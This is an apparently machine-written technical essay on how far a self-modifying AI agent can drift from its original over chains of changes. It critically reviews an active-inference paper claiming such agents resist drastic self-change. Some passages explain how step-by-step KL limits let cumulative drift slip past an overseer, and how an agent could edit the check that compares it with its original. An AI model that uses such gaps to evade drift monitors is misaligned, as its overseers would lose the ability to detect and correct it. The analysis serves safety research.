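# How Much an AI Agent Loses over Successive Self-Modifications, and Whether the Loss Can Be Bounded

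## Chains of self-modification and how to measure distance from the original

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own workings, such as its beliefs, goals or code. Software agents can do this because they are the same kind of thing as the world they act on. A program can edit files, and its own source code is a file. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, traces the capacity for self-improvement to this fact. It also raises the usual worry that an agent has no obvious way to make sure its original goals survive repeated self-improvement.

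A single self-modification is easier to analyze than a series. An agent that can edit itself once can do so again, and the edited agent makes the second edit. Changes that look harmless individually can add up to an agent that has little in common with the original. How fast the loss accumulates, and whether it has a limit, depends on how we define and measure it. It also depends on the path the changes take, since some agents keep moving in one direction while others wander or come back.

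### What can change

A modification chain is the sequence of models m0, m1, ..., mT that an agent passes through as it changes itself. Here, "model" means the whole agent at one moment, not only its picture of the world. The original model, m0, is the agent before the first change.

An active inference agent chooses its policy, the probabilities with which it picks its actions, by minimising one quantity that combines expected bad outcomes with expected uncertainty. *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (Buteau, 2026), a self-published paper, divides such an agent's model into four parts. Perception is a table of how likely each observation is in each hidden state of the world. Dynamics describe how actions lead from one state to the next, preferences specify which observations the agent seeks, and prior beliefs describe the state in which it expects to start. The policy is not a separate part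 because the agent computes it from these four.

Other designs store the policy itself and can edit it directly. An agent could also modify its memory or code. *MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026), a technical report, proposes a learning architecture that keeps a small set of policy numbers separate from an authoritative memory and from the slower base parameters. Each has its own writer and reset, so an auditor can tell which of them a change affected.

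Listing the parts of an agent that stayed the same is a poor way to measure how much it changed. Buteau points out that two agents with identical preferences can still act differently if their perception, dynamics or prior beliefs differ.

### Three kinds of loss

"Information loss" can mean at least three things here.

The original agent cannot foresee what its successor will do, because it has only its present model to predict with and the successor may be more capable. *Embedded Agency* lists Vingean reflection, the problem of reasoning about and trusting much smarter agents, among its open problems. An active inference agent counts this kind of uncertainty against a change when it considers modifying itself.

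Another is changed behaviour. The successor, placed in the same situation, acts differently from the original.

The last is unrecoverable content, which means that nobody could reconstruct the original from the successor. An agent loses information in this sense when it overwrites a memory, and so do models that train on their own output over successive generations.

These losses can occur separately. Suppose an agent replaces the rule "always cooperate" with "never cooperate" and keeps a copy of the old rule. It can predict its successor's every move and restore the original exactly, yet its behaviour has changed as much as possible. An agent that deletes a memory it would never have consulted loses information but acts just as before. An agent that installs an update it does not understand is uncertain how its successor will behave, even if the update turns out to do nothing. Bounding one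 kind of loss therefore does not bound the others, and a claim that an agent "loses little" should specify the kind of loss.

### Four measures

Three of the standard measures compare two probability distributions p and q, for example the action probabilities of an old and a new policy in the same situation.

**Total variation distance** is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event:

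$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a yes-or-no choice, it is the gap between the two probabilities, |p − q|. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If two policies are 0.4 apart, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the action, such as the chance of causing harm, differs between them by at most 0.4.

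**KL divergence** measures how badly one distribution predicts another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of p from q is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects q when p is the truth, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence of a 0.9 probability from a 0.5 probability is 0.37 nats, and the other way round it is 0.51. It also breaks the triangle inequality, and it becomes infinite if p allows something that q rules out. Buteau compares policies by total variation because a very decisive policy gives some actions almost no probability, so the KL divergence between two such policies can grow without limit, while total variation stays between 0 and 1.

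**Fisher-Rao distance** is the length of the shortest path between two distributions when small steps count by how distinguishable they are. For distributions over a finite list of outcomes, *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) gives it as

$$d_F(p,q)=2\arccos\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}\Big)$$

*How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) shows that replacing each probability by twice its square root maps every distribution to a point on a sphere of radius 2, where the Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the great-circle arc between two points. Buteau uses the same distance formula but mistakenly gives the radius as 1/2. The error matters for curvature, which *The analytic dually flat space of the mixture family* (2021) puts at 1/4. A move from 0.50 to 0.51 has length 0.020 on this scale, while a move from 0.98 to 0.99 has length 0.083, although total variation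 is 0.01 in both cases. Small shifts near certainty are easier to detect from data because they change the probability of the rare outcome by a large fraction, as the second move does by halving it. For an agent with several parts, Buteau adds the squares of the parts' distances and takes the square root.

For small steps KL divergence is approximately half the squared Fisher-Rao distance. The worked example below turns on that square.

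**Mutual information** is a different sort of quantity. It relates two uncertain things and says how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

H is entropy, the average surprise of an outcome, and H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose an agent thinks its successor will take some action with probability either 0.5 or 0.9, and considers the two equally likely. Its overall prediction is then 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.61 nats. If it knew which successor it would get, the entropy would average 0.51 nats. The difference of 0.10 nats is the mutual information between the action and the identity of the successor, which is the part of the uncertainty that comes from the self-modification. Buteau splits the original agent's uncertainty in the same way.

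Mutual information between the original and the latest model measures how much about the original can be inferred from the latest model. It is zero when nothing about which original the latest model came from can be inferred. Reversing every stored number leaves mutual information unchanged because the reversal can be undone, even if the model's behaviour is unrecognisable until then.

### Routes and reference points

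Given a distance between models, we can measure a chain of self-modifications in two ways. Path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive models, and endpoint distance is the distance from the original model to the latest. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, path length is at least as great as endpoint distance. Buteau makes the same distinction, calling them cumulative and endpoint magnitude, and ties alignment-relevant change to the endpoint.

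In a one-way chain, the distance from the original model never decreases. A cyclic chain returns to or near the original, once or repeatedly. For example, if an agent's probability of some action goes 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, the path length in total variation is 0.4 and the endpoint distance is 0. Many chains are neither one-way nor cyclic, such as a random walk that drifts outward with frequent steps back.

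Whoever checks a modified model can compare it with the original, which is a fixed reference, or with its immediate predecessor, which is a moving one. Moving references are common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards. For example, *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) assumes an upper bound on the KL divergence of each new policy from the one just before it. Such a bound is convenient because the predecessor is always available, but it guarantees less about the distance from the original than it seems to.

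### Why small steps do not add up simply

Suppose an agent either performs an action or does not, and each of four successive changes raises its probability of performing the action, from 0.5 at the start to 0.9 at the end.

| Change in probability | KL divergence, new from old (nats) | Square root of half the KL | Total variation | Fisher-Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0201 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.201 |
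| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.0216 | 0.104 | 0.1 | 0.210 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.0257 | 0.113 | 0.1 | 0.232 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.0367 | 0.135 | 0.1 | 0.284 |
| Sum over the four steps | 0.104 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.927 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 directly | 0.368 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 0.927 |

The four KL divergences sum to about 0.10 nats, but the divergence of the last policy from the first is about 0.37, more than three times as much. An overseer who treated the running total of step divergences as an upper bound on the overall divergence would be badly wrong. With total variation and Fisher-Rao distance, the steps on this straight route sum exactly to the distance between the first and last policies.

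The gap arises because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of Fisher-Rao distance. If a straight route consists of n equal steps of Fisher-Rao length δ, each step has a KL divergence of about δ²/2, so the steps sum to nδ²/2. The whole route has length nδ and a KL divergence of roughly n²δ²/2, which is n times the sum. Finer steps widen the gap. If the same route is divided into forty steps of 0.01, the step divergences sum to only about 0.011 nats, while the divergence between the ends is still 0.37.

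A limit on KL divergence can miss cumulative drift if it compares each model only with its predecessor. With a limit of 0.04 nats, this comparison allows all four steps. Measured from the original model, the same limit allows the move to 0.6 but rejects the move to 0.7, which is 0.08 nats from the original.

### A bound that does hold

KL limits on single steps still imply something about the total, by way of total variation. The link is Pinsker's inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) states in its usual form:

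$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

For a yes-or-no choice, this is equivalent to the KL divergence being at least 2(p − q)², as *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) derives.

Now let κt be the limit on the KL divergence of model t from model t − 1, and write the total variation between two models for the distance between their action probabilities in one given situation. By the triangle inequality the distance from the original is at most the sum of the step distances. By Pinsker's inequality each step distance is at most the square root of half that step's limit. Together:

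$$\mathrm{TV}(m_T,m_0)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{TV}(m_t,m_{t-1})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\kappa_t/2}$$

Zou and Donz prove this as a theorem about repeated policy updates. In the example, setting each limit to the actual step divergence gives a bound of 0.45, reasonably close to the true distance of 0.40. Most of the gap comes from the last step, where Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.135 for an actual change of 0.1. The inequality gets looser as probabilities approach 0 or 1. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) discusses this weakness and presents sharper versions. An overseer who knows only that every step stayed under 0.04 nats gets a looser bound of 0.57.

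The bound is uninformative on long chains, because total variation can never exceed 1 and a bound of 1 or more rules nothing out. With a limit of 0.02 nats per step, each step adds 0.1 to the bound, which reaches 1 after ten steps. The amount added per step is proportional to the square root of the limit, so extending the chain from ten steps to a hundred before the bound reaches 1 requires a limit a hundred times smaller, or 0.0002 nats.

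The bound also grows when the agent moves back toward its starting point. An agent that switches back and forth between 0.5 and 0.6 is never more than 0.1 from where it started, but after ten switches the sum of the steps reaches 1. The sum bounds the length of the path, and it applies to the endpoint only because the distance from start to end can't exceed that length.

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality caps total variation at the square root of 1 − exp(−KL), which is always below 1. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), this bound is tighter than Pinsker's once the KL divergence exceeds about 1.6 nats. That makes it useful for one large modification, but it is weaker than Pinsker's for small steps, so it doesn't provide the better bound needed for a long chain of them.

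Shrinking the divergence allowed at each step can keep the total bounded. *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games* (2026) analyses a training method whose step divergence falls at least as fast as the inverse cube of the step number. The square roots of these divergences then have a finite sum however long the chain runs, and the policy settles towards a limit. Whether that sum is below 1 depends on the constants. The same paper also analyses proximal policy optimisation, a common training method that clips oversized updates. On updates where the clip does not engage, the expected step divergences add up in proportion to the number of updates. This does not show that policies trained this way drift far from the original in practice.

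Qian and colleagues fix the number of rounds T in advance and set the step limit to 4 log|A|/T², where |A| is the number of available actions. Summing the square roots gives a bound on total variation of √(2 log|A|), whatever T is. This bound is already 1.18 for two actions, and total variation can't exceed 1, so it rules nothing out. A small enough constant with the same 1/T² schedule would give a meaningful bound. In either scheme, later changes have to be very small, so a mature agent could hardly revise itself, even for good reasons.

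Measuring every model against the original avoids having to add up the changes from each step. If each model must stay within 0.04 nats of the original, total variation from the original is at most 0.14, however many steps the chain has. This requires keeping a copy of the original and comparing each new model with it, and it rules out any large change, including a beneficial one.

Two further caveats apply to all these figures. First, Zou and Donz stress that their theorem holds for one history at a time, so a KL limit checked on the situations that came up in training does not control behaviour in other situations. Second, distance does not show whether a change is for better or worse. Zou and Donz also prove that for any two distinct policies, the new one does worse on some measure of performance. A small distance therefore limits how much harm a change can do in the situations the measurement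 covers, but it does not show that the change is harmless.

### Whether it is still the same agent

To measure distance from the original, we must first agree on what to compare. The example compared one action in one situation. If it had compared memories or source code instead, the same history could have counted as no change at all or as a complete replacement.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, a preprint under review, argues that this dependence goes deeper for agents that can rewrite the tests by which they recognise their own features. Perrier represents updating, telling features apart and self-description as mathematical operations, and examines whether their order matters. If an update alters the tests, and the self-description relies on those tests, then describing before updating will in general give a different result from updating before describing. Perrier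 concludes that identity claims are "regime-relative", so the same chain can count as continuous when the comparison covers only behaviour, and as broken when it also covers the agent's tests before and after the change. If the agent has split into several copies, choosing which one continues the original requires a rule from outside the system.

The argument is formal and does not provide a measure of distance from the original, and it applies only to agents whose self-description works as the paper assumes. It is still relevant to choosing a fixed reference, because keeping a copy of the original model, m0, is not enough if the agent can also edit the procedure that compares later models with it. An agent that acts like the original in every situation tried so far may still differ in which changes it would accept, so its users may consider it the same agent while an auditor who checks for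 this difference does not.

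## An active inference agent that prices a change to itself

An agent that penalizes uncertainty has its own reason to be careful about rewriting itself, since it can't be sure what it will become. Buteau builds a theory of self-limiting agents on this idea. In it, an active inference agent scores a change to itself on the same scale as any other plan, with a penalty that grows at least as fast as the square of the change's size. The agent would therefore avoid drastic self-modifications even if no one forbade them.

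Buteau, an independent researcher, published the paper on a personal website and says that AGI-26, the 2026 conference on artificial general intelligence, has accepted it after peer review. The editors of the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Iklé, Franz and colleagues, 2026), selected 60 full papers from 167 submissions. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the argument.

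### How an active inference agent chooses

Neuroscientists developed active inference as a theory of perception and action in brains, but it also applies to artificial agents. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has an internal model of the world and minimises two quantities. Variational free energy measures how badly the model fits past observations, and the agent lowers it by updating its beliefs. Expected free energy scores possible courses of action by how well they would satisfy the agent's preferences, and lower scores are better.

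The agent's model has four parts, with standard letters: A for perception, B for dynamics, C for preferences and D for prior beliefs. C is a probability distribution over observations that describes what the agent would like to see. Buteau distinguishes this from what the agent expects to see.

Suppose a robot's battery is either charged or low. The robot can't inspect the battery, but it can see a lamp that is green with probability 0.9 when the battery is charged and red with probability 0.9 when it is low. These probabilities make up A. The robot's preferences C are 0.9 for green and 0.1 for red.

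Buteau writes the expected free energy of a plan as

$$G=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(o)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here Q(o) is what the agent expects to observe if it follows the plan, and P̃(o) is what it would like to observe. Risk is the divergence between them. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations given the hidden state, so it is high if the agent's observations carry little information about where it is.

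Suppose the battery ends up charged with probability 0.8 if the robot drives to the charger and 0.3 if it stays put. The robot expects a green lamp with probability 0.74 if it drives and 0.34 if it stays, which gives risks of 0.10 and 0.91 nats. The ambiguity is 0.33 nats either way, because the lamp is equally reliable in both states. Adding risk and ambiguity gives a score of 0.43 for driving and 1.24 for staying.

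The agent turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax function, as *Normative active inference* (2025) describes:

$$P(\text{plan})\propto e^{-\gamma\,G(\text{plan})}$$

The number γ, called precision, sets how decisive the agent is. With γ = 1, the robot drives to the charger 69% of the time. With γ = 16, the value in Buteau's tests, it does so in all but about two of every million choices. Here "plan" means a sequence of actions, which the active inference literature often calls a policy, and "policy" means the probabilities the agent gives to its plans.

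### Self-modification as one more action

An active inference agent normally holds its model fixed while it compares plans. Buteau instead makes the model part of the hidden state, alongside the condition of the environment. Ordinary actions change only the environment, while self-modifying actions replace the model. The agent scores both kinds of action by expected free energy.

The agent's preferences still concern only observations, so it has no built-in preference for staying as it is. In Buteau's account, any reluctance to change has to come from the consequences the agent foresees. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) instead suggests extending C to cover the agent's own beliefs, so that an agent could dislike a change of mind in itself.

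The agent foresees them with its present model, the only one it has. Buteau assumes that the agent is confident about what this model is, and argues that an agent without that self-knowledge could not modify itself deliberately. It would have to study itself first, and what it learned would change its model.

### The cost of not knowing the successor

To score a change to its perception, the agent has to predict what its successor would observe. Buteau argues that an exact prediction would require the agent to run the successor's whole computation inside its own, and that the energy needed grows without limit as the prediction approaches exactness. If the agent makes no effort, it remains as uncertain as it can be. It therefore chooses the amount of effort that minimises the sum of the energy it uses and the ambiguity that remains, which, on Buteau's argument, leaves it less than certain.

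What remains is a probability distribution q over possible successors m̃. The agent averages their predictions, and the entropy of that average splits into two terms:

$$H[\hat P(o\mid s)]=\mathbb{E}_q\big[H[P_{\tilde m}(o\mid s)]\big]+I_q(o;\tilde m\mid s)$$

The first term is the average noise in the successors' perception. The second is mutual information, the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which successor will observe. This second term is zero for an agent that does not modify itself.

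Buteau then relates this term to distance, starting from the link between KL divergence and squared Fisher-Rao distance. Buteau also takes the spread of q to be at least in proportion to the distance between old and new perception, and concludes that for small changes

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[I_q(o;\tilde m\mid s)\big]\;\ge\;C\,d_F(A,\tilde A)^2$$

where C is a positive constant. Only perception appears on the right, because only A determines how likely an observation is in a given state.

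### The cost of a changed policy

Changes to dynamics, preferences or prior beliefs do not change A, so they add no ambiguity. Buteau evaluates them through risk. A change to any of the four parts can alter the successor's policy, and the present agent can predict the observations that policy would bring. If the robot came to prefer the red lamp, it would stop going to the charger. The present robot still prefers green, so it scores that future at 0.91 nats of risk instead of 0.10.

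Buteau claims that the increase in risk is at least a constant, C_risk, times the square of the distance between the two models over all four parts. If an agent's policy already minimises risk, a change can only raise it. The distance is squared because a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point and rises roughly like a parabola on either side.

The argument therefore holds only if the agent is close to that minimum. Buteau calls an agent "desperate" if it predicts, under its own model, that it will fail to satisfy its preferences. A desperate agent is far from the minimum, and a change to itself may bring it closer.

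The claimed increase holds for every small change only if the agent is exactly at the minimum. Suppose the robot is close to the minimum: it wants a green lamp with probability 0.90 and predicts one with probability 0.88. It then has a risk of 0.002 nats, and a modification that raises the predicted probability to 0.90 removes that risk.

### The assumptions and the theorem

Buteau states four assumptions:

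1. The agent scores self-modifications, and its own attempts to simulate them, with the expected free energy it uses for all other plans.
2. The agent's own inference uses up its computing power, so it cannot afford to simulate a successor exactly.
3. A change to the model always shifts the policy by at least a fixed fraction of the size of the change, except near points where a tiny change reverses the policy.
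4. Observations can reveal the change, which means that every parameter has a detectable effect and that the agent visits the relevant states often enough.

Theorem 1 has two parts. The first is the lower limit on mutual information given above, which Buteau says applies whether or not the agent is desperate. Buteau cites only the first and fourth assumptions for it, but it also needs the second, since Buteau accepts that no such limit would exist for an agent that had the resources for exact simulation.

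The other part concerns the whole score. It compares a plan that includes a modification with one that does not:

$$G(\text{modify})-G(\text{do not})\;\ge\;C\,d_F(A,\tilde A)^2+C_{\text{risk}}\,d_m^2$$

This inequality requires the third assumption, an agent that is not desperate, and a successor whose perception is on average at least as noisy as the present agent's. Buteau acknowledges that the bound on the total therefore does not cover an agent that improves its own perception, though improvement is a common reason for changing it.

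The third assumption is harder to accept than Buteau suggests. The smallest agents in the tests have 28 free numbers in their models and choose among nine plans. Because the nine probabilities must add up to 1, the policy has only eight free numbers. Any model can therefore change in at least 20 independent directions without altering the policy, to a first approximation. For these agents, these directions are exceptions to the assumption at every possible model, whereas Buteau describes the exceptions as a negligible subset of the possible models. A risk cost that depends on a changed policy cannot cover them.

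The step from a changed policy to changed observations also needs an assumption that the proof doesn't include. For example, two robots that reach the same charger by different routes have different policies but may see exactly the same lamp.

### Alignment drift

Buteau uses the theorem to argue that an agent which starts out aligned with its users' interests will find it costly to become misaligned. Misalignment here is δ, the total variation distance between the policy of the original agent and that of its successor. Because the softmax limits how fast the policy can respond to a change in the model, a shift of δ requires the model to move at least 2δ/γ. Squaring this distance and multiplying by C gives the corollary:

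$$\Delta G\;\ge\;\frac{4C}{\gamma^2}\,\delta^2$$

With γ = 16, the coefficient is C/64. Replacing the policy completely (δ = 1) would carry a penalty of at least C/64, and a shift of 0.1 would carry one of at least C/6400. Doubling γ divides the guaranteed penalty by four, so the guarantee is weakest for the most decisive agents. Buteau gives no value for C, so the size of the penalty in nats remains unknown.

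The limit of 2δ/γ depends on a constant K, which measures how fast the plans' scores change with the model. The derivation gives this limit only if K is at most 1, which the proof does not establish. In the tests, the policy's rate of response stayed below the limit, which supports the assumption for those agents.

A larger difficulty with applying the coefficient C to values is that it belongs to the ambiguity cost, and a change of preferences adds no ambiguity. For preference drift, Buteau replaces C with C_risk and the policy's rate of response with the reciprocal of the fraction in the third assumption. The paper gives no value for either replacement. The guarantee against changed values is therefore the one that depends on the third assumption and on the agent not being desperate.

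The corollary also sets aside tipping points, where a small change to the model reverses the policy. Buteau argues that such changes are penalized anyway, because uncertainty about the successor's policy makes them ambiguous. But in the theorem ambiguity depends only on perception, so a change of preferences at a tipping point adds none, and it may not add much risk either. With γ = 16, an agent gives two plans whose scores differ by 0.1 nats probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. A change of preferences that reverses the scores shifts 0.66 of the probability from one plan to the other, but by the present agent's scores the average loss is only about 0.07 nats. The loss is small because the agent was nearly indifferent between the plans, although the switch may matter a great deal to other people.

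### Tests on random agents

Buteau tested single modifications on randomly generated agents with three, five or eight hidden states, using 20 random seeds and γ = 16. Each modification changed one of the four parts, or a blend of them, by a Fisher-Rao distance of 0.05 or 0.6. Some agents had accurate models of their environment, some had inaccurate models but still expected to satisfy their preferences, and some were desperate.

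For changes to dynamics, preferences and prior beliefs, the program computed an ambiguity of about 10⁻¹⁶ nats, which is zero up to rounding error. This confirms that the code follows the theory, but the result was almost inevitable because those changes don't alter the table the program uses to compute ambiguity.

The risk results are more informative. The table gives the average increase in risk that the present agent predicts, in thousandths of a nat.

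| Part changed | Accurate model, change of 0.05 | Accurate model, change of 0.6 | Inaccurate model, change of 0.6 | Desperate agent, change of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (A) | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 | 2.02 |
| Dynamics (B) | −0.005 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Preferences (C) | 0.19 | 6.78 | 5.96 | 12.5 |
| Prior beliefs (D) | 0.002 | 0.34 | −0.11 | 4.28 |
| Blend | 0.03 | 0.85 | 1.55 | 0.69 |

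Large changes to preferences raised foreseen risk far more than large changes to anything else. For accurate agents, the increase was about 20 times as large as for prior beliefs and 400 times as large as for dynamics. This is the paper's best evidence for Buteau's claim that foreseen risk comes mainly from changes to values. It is also the only effect clearly larger than the noise in the setup, which Buteau puts at around one thousandth of a nat. Buteau concedes that the tests do not resolve how much changing dynamics or prior beliefs affects foreseen risk.

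Several averages are negative, although the text accompanying these results describes the increase as positive for every part. Changes to perception lowered foreseen risk in every group that was not desperate. Risk also rose roughly as distance to the power 1.0 to 1.2, whereas the theorem's lower limit rises as distance squared. This is consistent with the limit, because a straight line through zero lies above a parabola at small enough distances. But risk should rise quadratically for an agent that starts at its point of lowest risk. The nearly linear rise suggests that these agents started away from that point, where a step in the opposite direction lowers risk. The averages for preferences alone rise more steeply between the two sizes of change, with powers of about 1.4 for accurate agents and 2.0 for inaccurate ones.

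Desperate agents began with a foreseen risk of 0.37 to 0.42 nats, compared with 0.002 to 0.011 for other agents. Buteau searched a random sample of large modifications for the one that lowered this risk the most. The best one lowered it by 0.21 to 0.38 nats for desperate agents and by 0.002 to 0.011 for the others. Buteau reports that the reduction available to a desperate agent is 100 to 400 times larger, but comparing agents of the same size in Buteau's own figures gives a ratio of about 30 to 130.

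The best modification still left a desperate agent with a risk of 0.03 to 0.16 nats. This is the risk the agent would still face after changing itself, and it does not count against the change. A modification that cuts risk from 0.39 to 0.03 nats has an advantage of 0.36 nats, and the agent would refuse it only if it added more than 0.36 nats of ambiguity. Buteau therefore misreads the leftover risk in concluding from it that the restraint on self-modification weakens but does not disappear.

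Buteau considers this acceptable in an aligned agent, because its desperation would reflect a crisis that its users share, and they would want it to take risks to solve that crisis. An agent that is both desperate and misaligned is dangerous. Buteau relies on the corollary to keep an agent from becoming misaligned before it becomes desperate, and proposes that overseers watch for warning signs such as a rising baseline score and a shortening planning horizon.

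### Distance is not uncertainty

The ambiguity cost depends on the claim that an agent becomes less certain about its successor the more it changes itself. Suppose the robot decides to swap the colours of its lamp, so that red now indicates a charged battery. In each state, the new perception is a distance of 1.85 from the old one, where the maximum is π (about 3.14). But the robot knows exactly what it will become. Its successor's lamp is as reliable as before, and the mutual information is zero. The ambiguity cost is therefore also zero, even though the change is large.

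Now suppose the robot cleans its lamp and expects the reliability in the charged state to become either 0.85 or 0.95, with equal probability. The expected reliability is still 0.9, and both possible successors are close to the present robot. This time the mutual information is 0.014 nats, but the average noise falls by the same amount, so total ambiguity doesn't change.

Buteau would answer that a real agent cannot know its successor exactly, because exact simulation takes too much computation. But most of that computation goes into simulating how the successor reasons and chooses its plans. The ambiguity term depends only on the entries of A, which an agent can read if it wrote the new table itself. The answer works better for an agent that installs a component it can't inspect, such as a trained neural network.

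Even for that agent, Buteau asserts the link between distance and uncertainty without deriving it. Buteau argues that the trade-off between effort and accuracy forces uncertainty to grow with the size of the change, but gives no formula for the penalty on effort or for how much uncertainty effort removes. KL divergence is about half the squared distance, but this does not supply the derivation, because the divergence compares the old perception with the new one and involves no uncertainty about either.

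If the agent's typical error about its successor is a fixed fraction k of the distance d between them, mutual information is roughly k²d²/2, which gives the quadratic law. If the error is constant, mutual information doesn't grow with distance. If the error grows with the square of the distance, as it does when someone extends a curve along a straight line, mutual information grows with the fourth power. When Buteau estimated mutual information directly in the tests on chains of changes, it grew as distance to the power of 4.4 to 4.9. Buteau takes this to mean that the actual value lies above the theoretical minimum. But a curve that steep falls below any quadratic when the changes are small enough, and small changes are the ones the theorem covers.

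The trade-off between effort and accuracy does not produce a quadratic law by itself either. Suppose an agent that makes no effort is left with uncertainty equal to half the square of the change's size, and e units of effort divide this uncertainty by 1 + e. The agent minimizes the remaining uncertainty plus 0.02 nats per unit of effort. For a change of size 0.4, the best choice is one unit of effort, which leaves 0.04 nats of uncertainty. For a change of size 0.8, it is three units, which leave 0.08 nats. Doubling the change therefore doubles the remaining uncertainty, whereas a quadratic law would quadruple it. For changes smaller than 0.2, the best choice is no effort and the uncertainty is quadratic, but only because the example assumed it.

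Buteau also claims that effort and remaining uncertainty can never add up to less than the total when the agent makes no effort. But in the example, they add up to 0.14 nats for the larger change, compared with 0.32 nats when the agent makes no effort. An agent that can choose how much effort to make will make some only if that lowers the total.

The ambiguity cost also has an upper limit. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the observations, so it is at most 0.69 nats per time step with two lamp colours, and at most 2.48 with the 12 observations of Buteau's largest agents. The cost therefore can't become infinite for an agent with a finite list of observations, although Buteau claims that it does if the agent ruins its perception so badly that observations no longer reveal some of its parameters. A parameter that observations can't reveal contributes no mutual information. Because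 the cost is limited, a modification with a large enough expected benefit can always outweigh it.

### Uncertainty as a reason to change

In most versions of active inference, agents are drawn to uncertainty they can expect to resolve. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, write expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty, where novelty is what the agent expects to learn about the parameters of its model. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) explains that, because novelty is subtracted, agents look for the observations most likely to change their beliefs about those parameters.

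Buteau's shorter formula leaves out novelty, but the issue returns once the model is part of the hidden state. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that risk plus ambiguity can also be written in a form that subtracts the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. If the successor's model is one of those hidden states, the mutual information that Buteau adds as a penalty should count in the modification's favour. The proof avoids this by computing ambiguity from the environment's state alone, without the model that Buteau had just added to the state.

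For the robot with the uncertain lamp, the standard formula gives an ambiguity of 0.311 nats in the charged state, which is the average noise of the two possible lamps. A lamp known to be 0.9 reliable would have an ambiguity of 0.325 nats, which is worse, so the robot would prefer the lamp it knows less about.

Buteau's choice is defensible. The agent that decides on the change won't exist afterwards in its present form, so it may have no use for what its successor learns. Buteau also notes that an agent learns less from imagined outcomes than from observed ones. But a special rule for self-modification conflicts with the first assumption, that the agent scores changes to itself the same way it scores everything else.

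### Mistaken agents and current systems

The penalty Buteau describes for self-modification doesn't limit how far an agent can move. Buteau also didn't test whether agents would accept the penalty, but only computed it for different modifications without letting agents choose among them. Buteau proposes a test in which an agent picks from a list of possible successors at different distances. If it chose distant successors as readily as near ones, the theory would fail as an account of what deters agents.

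Buteau also acknowledges that the penalty discourages changes to whatever model the agent has, even an inaccurate one. In the tests on agents with inaccurate models, changes that brought the model closer to reality had a high predicted penalty even though they lowered the risk the agent actually faced. A misaligned agent would likewise predict a high penalty for becoming aligned, so the correction would have to come from outside. The theorem does not assign a penalty to changes that outsiders make, whether they are repairing the agent or tampering with it.

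Buteau also states that contemporary deep learning systems do not have this architecture, so the results do not directly apply to them. Some current systems do modify themselves. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, tests each new version and keeps an archive of varied versions to build on. It judges a modification by how well the modified agent performs, whereas Buteau's agent would have to evaluate the modification before making it.

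## How the price adds up over one-way, wandering and cyclic chains

An agent that estimates its loss from one change to itself must also estimate the loss from a series of changes, because its successor can make more. Buteau's second theorem gives a lower limit on the total loss. The limit depends on how far each model in the chain is from the original, so the loss can differ widely between chains with the same number of equally long steps. It is largest for a chain that keeps going in one direction and very small for one that keeps returning to the original.

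This holds only if the original agent judges the whole chain in advance. If each successor judges only the next change, the agent can cover any distance with almost no loss by taking small enough steps.

### The theorem for chains

Let A₀ be the original agent's perception, Aₜ the perception of the model at time step t, and qₜ the original agent's beliefs about what that model will be. Theorem 2 states that

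$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_s\big[I_{q_t}(o;m_t\mid s)\big]\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}g\big(d_F(A_0,A_t)\big),\qquad g(d)\ge C\,d^2$$

The left side is the total ambiguity over T time steps from not knowing the successor. The right side adds up a penalty that, for small distances from the original perception, grows at least as fast as the square of the distance.

The proof of Theorem 2 applies the single-change theorem at every time step, with m0 as the old model and mₜ as the new one, and adds up the results. This works because the original agent always makes the prediction, extrapolating from its own perception no matter how many models lie in between. Any weakness in the single-change theorem therefore also affects Theorem 2, including the unproven link between distance and uncertainty.

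Only changes to perception add to the right side of the bound, so an agent could change its preferences at every step for a hundred steps without increasing it.

### Three growth laws

Suppose the agent's perception moves in a straight line, in steps of length δ. After t steps it is tδ from the original, and the total is

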